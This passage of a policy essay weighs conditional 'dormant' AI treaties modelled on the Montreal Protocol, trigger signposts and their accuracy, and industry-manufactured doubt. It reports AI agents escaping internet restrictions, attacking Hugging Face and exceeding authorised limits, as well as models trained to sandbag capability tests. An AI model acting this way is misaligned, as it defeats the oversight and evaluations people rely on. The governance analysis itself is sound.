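National law may not follow the treaty automatically either. For 2005, the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide, a pesticide, for critical uses, provided it took existing stocks into account. An environmental group sued the EPA, saying it had ignored the conditions. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2006), a US appeals court held that such later decisions by the parties were not enforceable law. The court reasoned that otherwise an international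 body might be making American law, or changing a treaty without the Senate. Adjustments to the protocol have a firmer basis because Congress included them in its definition of the protocol. But for methyl bromide, Congress also told the EPA to be no stricter than the treaty's schedule as of 21 October 1998.

### What AI shares with the ozone layer

AI resembles the ozone problem in some useful ways. Few companies make the advanced chips that AI depends on, and the UN's scientific panel could carry out regular assessments.

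The differences between the Montreal Protocol and an AI agreement are larger than the similarities. The protocol limits tonnes of gas, weighted by how much ozone each gas destroys, and no comparable unit exists for dangerous AI. Industry could replace CFCs with other products, but no known safe substitute for the most capable AI systems would give a state the same advantages. No country expected to lose a military lead by giving up CFCs, as some might by limiting AI.

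AI also changes faster. If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every 4.6 months, it will grow more than a thousandfold in the four years allowed between ozone assessments. It would more than triple in the eight months that the London adjustments took to enter into force. If an AI treaty copied the protocol's timetable, its adjustments could be based on models no longer in use.

New methods would cause a problem like the one with the new gases. If a treaty let governments adjust only a cap on training compute, they couldn't use the adjustment procedure to limit the compute a model uses when it answers questions. The treaty would therefore have to define its scope broadly, for instance by what a system can do.

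### A treaty with dormant obligations

Holden Karnofsky described the basic form of such an agreement for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model reaches a dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to guard its weights against theft and stop users from getting such help. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy models that would exceed them.

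Scholefield, Martin and Barten apply the idea to states in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). They propose a "conditional" treaty under which models above a compute threshold would face audits of the model, its security and its developer's management. Some duties would apply from the first day, but a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development only if it found the risk unacceptable.

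A complete treaty of this kind would need at least:

- duties that start at once, such as reporting large training runs and admitting inspectors
- the dormant limit itself, written in enough detail for parliaments to ratify it and pass the laws that put it into effect
- the signposts, their trigger values and the tests that measure them
- a body that certifies whether a trigger has been reached, with a deadline for its answer
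- a rule for what happens if the parties disagree with that answer
- a way to end the limit, and a way to update the signposts.

The methyl bromide case shows why the second item matters. American courts have less reason to see an obligation as new law made abroad if legislators approved it before the trigger brought it into force.

Scientists have already proposed some signposts. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others drew "red lines" that included AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out serious cyber attacks on their own. These red lines describe dangers but don't define how to measure them. The table shows what would be needed to turn them and some other ideas into triggers, using illustrative trigger values and certifiers.

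| Signpost | Possible trigger | Who could certify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A run above a set size | Inspectors at data centres | Dangerous models need less compute each year |
| Cyber attacks | A model breaks into well-defended test networks without help | Several national testing institutes | A model may recognise the test |
| Help with weapons | Beginners succeed much more often with AI than without it | Independent scientists | A trial takes months |
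| AI research done by AI | AI speeds up a company's research by a set factor | Auditors inside the company | No agreed way to measure it |
| Serious incidents | Agents escape their developer's control | Investigators with access to the logs | Some harm has already happened |

A testing institute may understand the results better than a diplomat, but governments are unlikely to let another country's institute stop their companies. Several institutes, at least one from each major power, could instead run the same tests and publish the results together. Their scientists would certify the results, and the treaty would already specify what happens next. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the parties vote on whether to tighten controls after expert panels report to them.

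The rules could also tighten in stages. A first trigger might require more frequent testing and better protection of model weights. A second might stop larger training runs, and a third might also restrict the use of existing models. A false alarm at the first stage would then do little harm.

### What a trigger is worth

In the treaty example, suppose that the governments sign a dormant treaty in the first period, and that it takes effect at the start of the second if a trigger fires. The numbers are again illustrative. The trigger fires in 90 per cent of cases in which AI is dangerous and in 10 per cent of cases in which it isn't. The treaty is then worth

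0.4 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 4 = 3.6 − 0.24 = 3.36

The dormant treaty is slightly better than signing a permanent treaty now, which is worth 3.2. Waiting to negotiate is worth 4s, where s is the chance of reaching an agreement in time once the governments know that AI is dangerous. The dormant treaty is therefore better than waiting if s is below 84 per cent.

That comparison slightly understates the case for the dormant treaty, because governments can still try to negotiate if the trigger misses a real danger, which adds 0.4s. With this included, the dormant treaty is better if s is below 93 per cent, provided that having it doesn't make governments less willing to negotiate again.

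The dormant treaty also suits governments that disagree about the danger. The table assumes an even chance of a late agreement.

| Probability that AI is dangerous | Permanent treaty now | Dormant treaty | Wait, then negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.4 | 1.48 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.36 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 8.8 | 5.24 | 3.0 |

The first government would refuse a permanent treaty and the third would much prefer one, but all three would rather have the dormant treaty than wait. A more cautious government might also accept the dormant treaty because nobody knows yet whose companies will be ahead when the trigger fires, which the table doesn't account for.

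The accuracy of the trigger matters a great deal. If H is the share of dangerous cases in which it fires and F the share of harmless ones, the treaty is worth

4H − 2.4F

Each extra percentage point of real danger detected makes up for about 1.7 extra points of false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, the dormant treaty beats signing now only if the trigger catches more than 86 per cent of dangerous cases. Nobody has shown that any warning sign for AI is that accurate. To beat waiting, with an even chance of a late agreement, the trigger only has to catch 56 per cent of dangerous cases.

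These values also assume that governments comply whenever the trigger fires. If they comply only with probability k, the treaty is worth 3.36k. With an even chance of a late agreement, k must be above 60 per cent for the dormant treaty to be worth more than waiting.

### What company thresholds did in 2026

AI companies have had conditional rules of this kind since 2023, so there is some evidence on whether k is high. That year, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

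Anthropic removed its promise as its models approached the levels the promise was written for, which is a serious warning for conditional treaties. But its new policy justifies carrying on by the risk that rivals might not stop. A treaty that bound the main rivals would address that risk if each could check on the others. The case therefore counts heavily against triggers that bind one company, but less against triggers that bind all the main rivals.

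OpenAI kept its thresholds and acted on them, at least in part. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber attacks, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, and it paused whatever internal work on the model didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached Critical.

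A rule that applies when a developer can't rule out a danger is better than one that requires proof, because uncertainty then leads to more protection. But such a rule also takes effect by mistake more often. In this case, OpenAI's later finding justified its caution.

OpenAI still began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after confirming the level, but limited its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers. That may have been reasonable, and it is consistent with the framework, which asks for safeguards rather than a halt. But OpenAI had set the threshold, judged whether its model had crossed it, and decided which safeguards were enough. Competition can also weaken the framework's triggers, because OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

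OpenAI's broadest pauses came after incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a pause in other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

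These pauses show that a company can stop within days, far faster than states can adopt or adjust a treaty. A dormant treaty could use that speed if national law let a regulator order the stop as soon as the trigger was certified. The pauses also support using incidents as signposts, because OpenAI went further in response to incidents than in response to its capability thresholds. But the pauses had no rule for ending them that outsiders could apply. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident of its additional safeguards, which leaves the judgment with the company that loses money while it waits.

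### When triggers fail

A developer that will face a limit at a certain score has a reason to stay just below it. It could game the test by splitting one model into several, submitting a weaker version, or training the model to do badly on the relevant questions. Testers can respond with unannounced tests and access to the models that companies use internally. They can also watch more than one signpost. If two signposts each catch 90 per cent of dangers and raise false alarms 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, a treaty that responds to either is worth 3.50 in the example, compared with 3.22 for one that requires both. As with layers of verification, the two signposts shouldn't share a weakness, so it is better to combine a capability test with incident reports or inspections than with another capability test.

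An AI trigger has to be set well below the dangerous level, or the limit will take effect too late. Suppose that models become dangerous once they can complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, and that a limit takes a year to put into effect. If the length of the tasks they can complete (their time horizon) doubles every 4.6 months, the trigger has to be about 160 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the trigger has to be 58 hours. Both are far above the 16 hours that METR's tests could measure reliably in May 2026.

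A lower trigger causes more false alarms. If an earlier trigger raised H from 90 to 95 per cent but F from 10 to 30 per cent, the treaty's value would fall from 3.36 to 3.08. Shortening the lead time is usually the better remedy, since governments that have already passed the laws and trained the inspectors can set the trigger closer to the danger and still act in time.

Some governments may reject the result of even an accurate test, and the rule for settling the dispute can then matter more than the test. Suppose the United States and China each have a 70 per cent chance of accepting a correct warning, independently of each other. If both must agree before the limit applies, it applies 49 per cent of the time. If it applies unless both reject the warning, it applies 91 per cent of the time. The 50 per cent cut in the Montreal Protocol follows the logic of the second rule. That rule also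 makes false alarms harder to cancel, so some states may refuse to sign.

Making the restrictions temporary would make the default easier to accept. If they lapsed after a quarter of the second period unless the parties confirmed them, a false alarm would cause a loss of 1 instead of 4. The dormant treaty would then be worth 3.54, as long as the parties confirmed the restrictions when the danger was real.

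States may accept a limit before it applies to them, then try to renegotiate it when it is about to bind. The loss from complying is most visible then, and a state whose companies are ahead has the most to lose. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI nine days before they were due to apply, and Anthropic dropped its pledge before ever having to pause under it.

A treaty can make late changes harder without forbidding them. It can require a larger majority to loosen a limit than to tighten it, and long notice from a state that wants to leave. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice, whereas a state can leave the Council of Europe's AI convention in three to four months, which might be less time than the dormant limit needs to take effect. A fund like the one for CFCs could compensate the countries that lose most.

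Such rules won't stop a major power that has decided to leave. The limit is more likely to last if governments still want it after the trigger has fired. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this condition time-consistency and prove that their adaptive speed limit meets it. Governments can test for it before they sign by rehearsing the trigger, with each one working out which training runs it would have to stop and what it would lose by stopping them. If a government wouldn't accept the result in a rehearsal, its signature adds little to k.

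## Requests for more evidence as a way to delay rules

A government that signs a dormant treaty has to say in advance what evidence would make it accept a limit. People who ask for more evidence before any rule is made often don't specify what evidence would be enough. Some have a sound reason to wait, because later information can improve a decision. Others oppose any rule and ask for more research because that is easier than admitting their opposition.

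It is hard to tell from a request for more evidence whether the speaker wants the evidence or wants to delay rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares statements from three debates. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco told the US Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that the risks of AI might justify the precautions in a Californian bill, but that "current evidence suggests otherwise". The similarity of these statements doesn't prove that the speakers had the same motives.

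### Tobacco

In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. By 1954, scientists considered the link proven, according to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*. In January 1954, the main American tobacco companies advertised in more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof, and promised to pay for research.

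*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded tobacco chief executives that supporting science would sow more doubt than shunning it. They set up a research committee to fund sceptics and keep the question open. The phrase "Doubt is our product" appears in an internal memo from the company Brown & Williamson, quoted in ProMarket (2020).

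Meanwhile the evidence grew. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report drew on 25 studies that compared patients with healthy people and seven that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. In those seven studies, smokers died of lung cancer about 11 times as often as non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*.

The companies also denied that nicotine was addictive, partly for legal reasons. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an industry memo that calls the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", since a company can't defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker is addicted.

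The US government sued the tobacco companies for racketeering in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006, finding that they had known for at least fifty years that smoking caused disease and had repeatedly denied it, according to SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*. *Compromise or Capitulation?* reports that an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009 and said the companies had "made the statements with intent to deceive".

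The United States first required health warnings on cigarette packets in 1966, 12 years after scientists considered the link proven. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty took effect in 2005, 51 years after that point. President George W. Bush's administration signed the treaty but didn't send it to the Senate for ratification, according to *Policy Coherence in US Tobacco Control*. Nobody can say how much of this delay came from manufactured doubt, because rules could also have been delayed by the many voters who smoked and by farmers' and treasuries' dependence on tobacco. The companies' role is clearer after Kessler's ruling, because they appealed for 11 years before they began publishing the corrections it required, as Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022) describe in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*.

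Tobacco companies also used voluntary agreements to prevent binding rules. A 1989 planning document shows that they knew such agreements were ineffective, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. This is a reason to ask companies that sign voluntary AI accords whether they would accept the same duties in law, though it does not prove that those accords are made in bad faith.

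### Fossil fuels

Scientists at the oil company Exxon began projecting global warming in the late 1970s. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported in 2023 that 63 to 83 per cent of the company's projections from 1977 to 2003 had proved accurate. The projections averaged about 0.2°C of warming per decade.

The company expressed more doubt in public than it did internally. In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes looked at material that took a position on whether people were warming the planet. About 80 per cent of the company's internal documents accepted that they were, while about 81 per cent of its newspaper advertisements expressed doubt. The company, now called ExxonMobil, says the researchers chose the documents selectively.

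Other companies joined the campaign. A plan by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, leaked in 1998. It proposed building relationships with "all major scientists whose research in this field supports our position" and giving grants for advocacy.

The United Nations climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and the Kyoto Protocol's binding limits on emissions entered into force 15 years later, without the United States. Doubt about the science was only one cause of the delay and the US absence. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators could hold that view even if they fully accepted the science.

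### A model of manufactured doubt

Bramoullé and Orset (2018), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, model an industry whose pollution may be harmful. Scientists estimate the probability of harm, while the industry, which gains from weak regulation, pays for reassuring reports. The public treats these reports as independent science, and a "populist" government regulates according to what the public believes.

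If scientists put the probability of harm at p, the public's belief after n industry reports is

p / (p + (1 − p) × wⁿ)

where w is the chance that a real study is right, divided by the chance that it is wrong. If studies are right two times in three, w is 2 and each report halves the odds of harm in the public's mind.

A single misleading report of this kind can change a government's decision. In the treaty example, if scientists put the probability of danger at 0.6, governments should sign now. But one such report lowers the public's belief to 0.43, just below the 0.44 threshold for signing, so a populist government waits, with an expected loss of 2.8.

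The industry doesn't always find the reports worth their cost. If scientists think harm is unlikely, regulation will be light anyway, so the industry has little reason to buy them. As scientists become more worried, it buys more reports to hold public belief at the level that suits it best, and then stops abruptly. In the numerical example from Bramoullé and Orset (2015), an earlier version of the paper, the industry buys reports when scientists put the probability of harm between 0.3 and 0.97, which keeps the public's estimate at 0.3. By the formula, that takes about five reports when the scientists' estimate is 0.9 and seven when it is 0.97. At 0.97, the reports cost as much as the industry gains from weaker rules, so it stops buying them and the public's estimate jumps from 0.3 to 0.97.

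This fits the long lag between scientific agreement and regulation. It also fits Philip Morris's concession in 1997 that smoking was addictive under some definitions, though the company had also suffered severe legal losses by then. The model doesn't prove that any particular delay happened this way.

In the model, a populist government benefits when the public is reassured, even falsely, so it may fund extra research because this can create uncertainty for the industry to exploit. Bramoullé and Orset therefore recommend that an independent agency decide on research funding. If scientists in the model initially put the probability of harm at 0.9, society gets about 10 per cent of the best achievable welfare under a populist government, but about 53 per cent if such an agency funds the science.

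When harm is likely, the agency pays for far more research than would otherwise be worthwhile, so that scientists become too certain for the industry to compete with their findings. When harm seems unlikely, it funds almost none, because partial evidence would help the industry mislead people. The second policy would be dangerous if applied to AI, because governments that had wrongly judged a risk to be small would lose the research that could warn them of it.

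A less drastic remedy is to disclose who paid for the reports, which mislead people only if they don't know or don't consider the source of the funding. But Bramoullé and Orset cite evidence that journals' disclosure rules may miss financial ties. They also find that, under a condition they consider natural, the industry misleads the public more when it faces a tax on emissions than when it faces a direct limit.

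The model has only one lobby. Bramoullé and Orset expect that an opposing environmental lobby would make the industry spend more, but might also make it give up sooner. A treaty may be easier to block than a national law, because an industry has to sway opinion in only one state whose participation is essential.

### Evidence standards in AI policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policies that commit governments heavily should be based on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed milestones such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues consider the milestones too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met, and argue that existing reports may already meet some of them. They also point out that five of the 17 authors had company ties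 that the article did not disclose.

Casper and colleagues' main argument is that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food makers may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, and are more like a requirement to print nutrition labels.

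They list 15 such measures, including registering the most capable models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had adopted nine in full as of February 2025. The United States and Britain had each adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

Some evidence will never exist unless the law requires companies to record it. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers, because an opponent can use the documents in court. The tobacco memo on addiction reflects the same concern. If the law required developers to document risks, they could no longer stay silent about them, and Casper and colleagues expect that outside scrutiny of the documents would push developers towards better practice.

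Another drawback of waiting for ordinary research to fill the gap is that AI companies do much of that research themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Companies can also keep what they learn to themselves. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft corrected the fault but never published a report on the cause.

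The comparison with tobacco has limits. Tobacco companies publicly denied a danger they had privately recognised, whereas several AI companies publish tests of dangerous capabilities in their own models, and their leaders have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Much of the uncertainty about AI also concerns systems nobody has built, so there may be no concealed evidence that would settle it.

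Casper and colleagues may also underestimate the cost of process rules. They say the downside of registration is that some companies would do more paperwork than regulators intended, which is plausible. But independent risk assessments cost more, especially if technical standards come late, as they did under the EU's AI Act.

Bommasani and many of the same researchers have since moved closer to this position. They now recommend testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers. They warn that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they have disclosed several of their own ties to companies. The two groups still differ in emphasis, mainly over how much governments should focus on marginal risk, but both positions support an early duty to report incidents.

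### Lobbying from both directions

AI companies have both asked for rules and resisted them. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. OpenAI's declared spending on US federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

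Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

Critics of regulation make the opposite charge, that leading companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", which means gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it.

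Exaggerating the danger would distort a decision as much as false reassurance does. Suppose scientists put the probability of danger at 0.3, which is low enough that governments should wait. If one misleading report doubles the odds the public assigns to danger, the public's estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.46 and a populist government signs the treaty, with an expected loss of 2.6.

The charge that AI companies support rules to hold back competitors is more plausible for some rules than others. Licensing requirements favour companies that already have lawyers and money. But California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it places little burden on small competitors. A company's warning can also be true even if the company gains from it, so governments need evidence from people who gain nothing either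 way.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Formal expert meetings followed in 2017, the year Russia argued that the main problem in the discussion was the lack of working examples. In 2018, the United States called negotiations on any new instrument premature and argued that greater autonomy could make weapons more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument the same year, but decisions require consensus and several military powers objected.

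The talks did produce some agreement. In 2019, the parties endorsed 11 principles, including that the laws of war apply to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In 2023, they told the experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument in time for a conference in 2026.

Meanwhile, the examples that Russia had said were missing began to appear. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a connection to an operator, though the report didn't establish that these had killed anyone on their own. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine now use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target. Because a human usually chooses that target, a government can still say that fully autonomous weapons are rare, though no longer that the technology is hypothetical.

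Before the conference of November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to draft binding rules within a year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations, and nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding commitment. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. A compromise negotiated through the night extended the work to 2028.

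The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the new mandate a concrete result that would help states decide which weapons to ban and which to permit. That is a real task, but mostly a political choice. States could have tested the American claim about civilian deaths, for instance by comparing how well people and machines recognise civilians in trials. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban ran three global tests, but the weapons talks never set up a comparable programme. After the decision, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", the Los Angeles Times reported.

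A lack of evidence was probably not the main obstacle to limits on autonomous weapons. States that expect a military advantage from these weapons have a reason to resist limits whatever the evidence shows. Some also argue openly that existing law is enough, which may be wrong but isn't a request for more research.

### Four tests of a request for delay

Waiting for information is valuable only if the information can arrive, arrives in time and could change the decision. Governments can therefore ask four things of anyone who wants to delay a rule until there is more evidence:

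- What evidence is missing?
- Who will pay to collect it?
- By what date will you decide?
- What finding would change your answer?

The tobacco companies would have passed these tests if someone had applied them carelessly. They paid for research, and in 1954 George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product was harmful. The money therefore has to go to researchers independent of the people asking for delay, and someone else has to judge whether the decisive finding has arrived. A deadline also needs a consequence, because otherwise the parties can set another, as they could when the weapons talks reached their 2026 deadline.

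The treaty example shows how much confidence a government needs before it agrees to wait. Suppose that a sincere request comes with research that has a 90 per cent chance of revealing the truth in time, while a tactical request produces nothing. If h is the probability that the request is sincere, waiting is worth

1.6 + 2.4 × 0.9 × h

Waiting is worth more than the 3.2 for signing now only if h, the probability that a request is sincere, is above 74 per cent. Suppose half of all requests are sincere, and 80 per cent of sincere requests pass the tests but only 20 per cent of tactical ones do. A request that passes is then 80 per cent likely to be sincere, so the governments should wait. If lobbyists learn to get 40 per cent of tactical requests past the tests, that probability falls to 67 per cent and the governments should sign.

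A request for more evidence can fail these tests and still be made in good faith. A scientist may want more evidence without having the money to collect it, and a lobbyist may be right that a rule is premature. The tests are still useful, because a request that will produce no evidence is a poor reason to wait even when it is sincere.

Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. The same questions apply to people who want to stop AI development until there is more evidence that it is safe. A statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

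| Test | Casado's condition for new rules | The statement's condition for lifting a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Names the missing evidence | Partly: the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems | Partly: consensus that development would be safe and controllable |
| Pays for independent research | No public commitment comparable to his firm's election spending is apparent | Partly: the institute has funded safety research |
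| Accepts a date | No | No |
| Says what would change the answer | Only in general: no level of added risk | Only in general: no measure of consensus |

The statement is slightly better on funding, but neither position includes a date or a measurable finding. Supporters of each also get the outcome they prefer for as long as the evidence is missing. If governments followed Casado, companies would keep building under existing law, and if governments followed the statement, nobody could build superintelligence.

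Both could be more specific. Someone who shares Casado's view could set a date for an independent trial and agree to mandatory testing if it showed that beginners were twice as likely to succeed at dangerous laboratory work with AI as with the internet alone. The statement's supporters could name the body that would judge whether scientists agree, the share who would have to agree, and the safety tests they would accept.

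Governor Gavin Newsom of California came closer to meeting the tests. In September 2024, he vetoed the AI bill that Lofgren had opposed, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". At the same time, he announced an expert group, which published its final report in June 2025. Three months later, he signed the law that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. He hadn't said in 2024 what finding would persuade him, and the new law leaves out the vetoed bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The year's delay led to rules that mainly produce evidence, and California still had no general limit on what developers could build.
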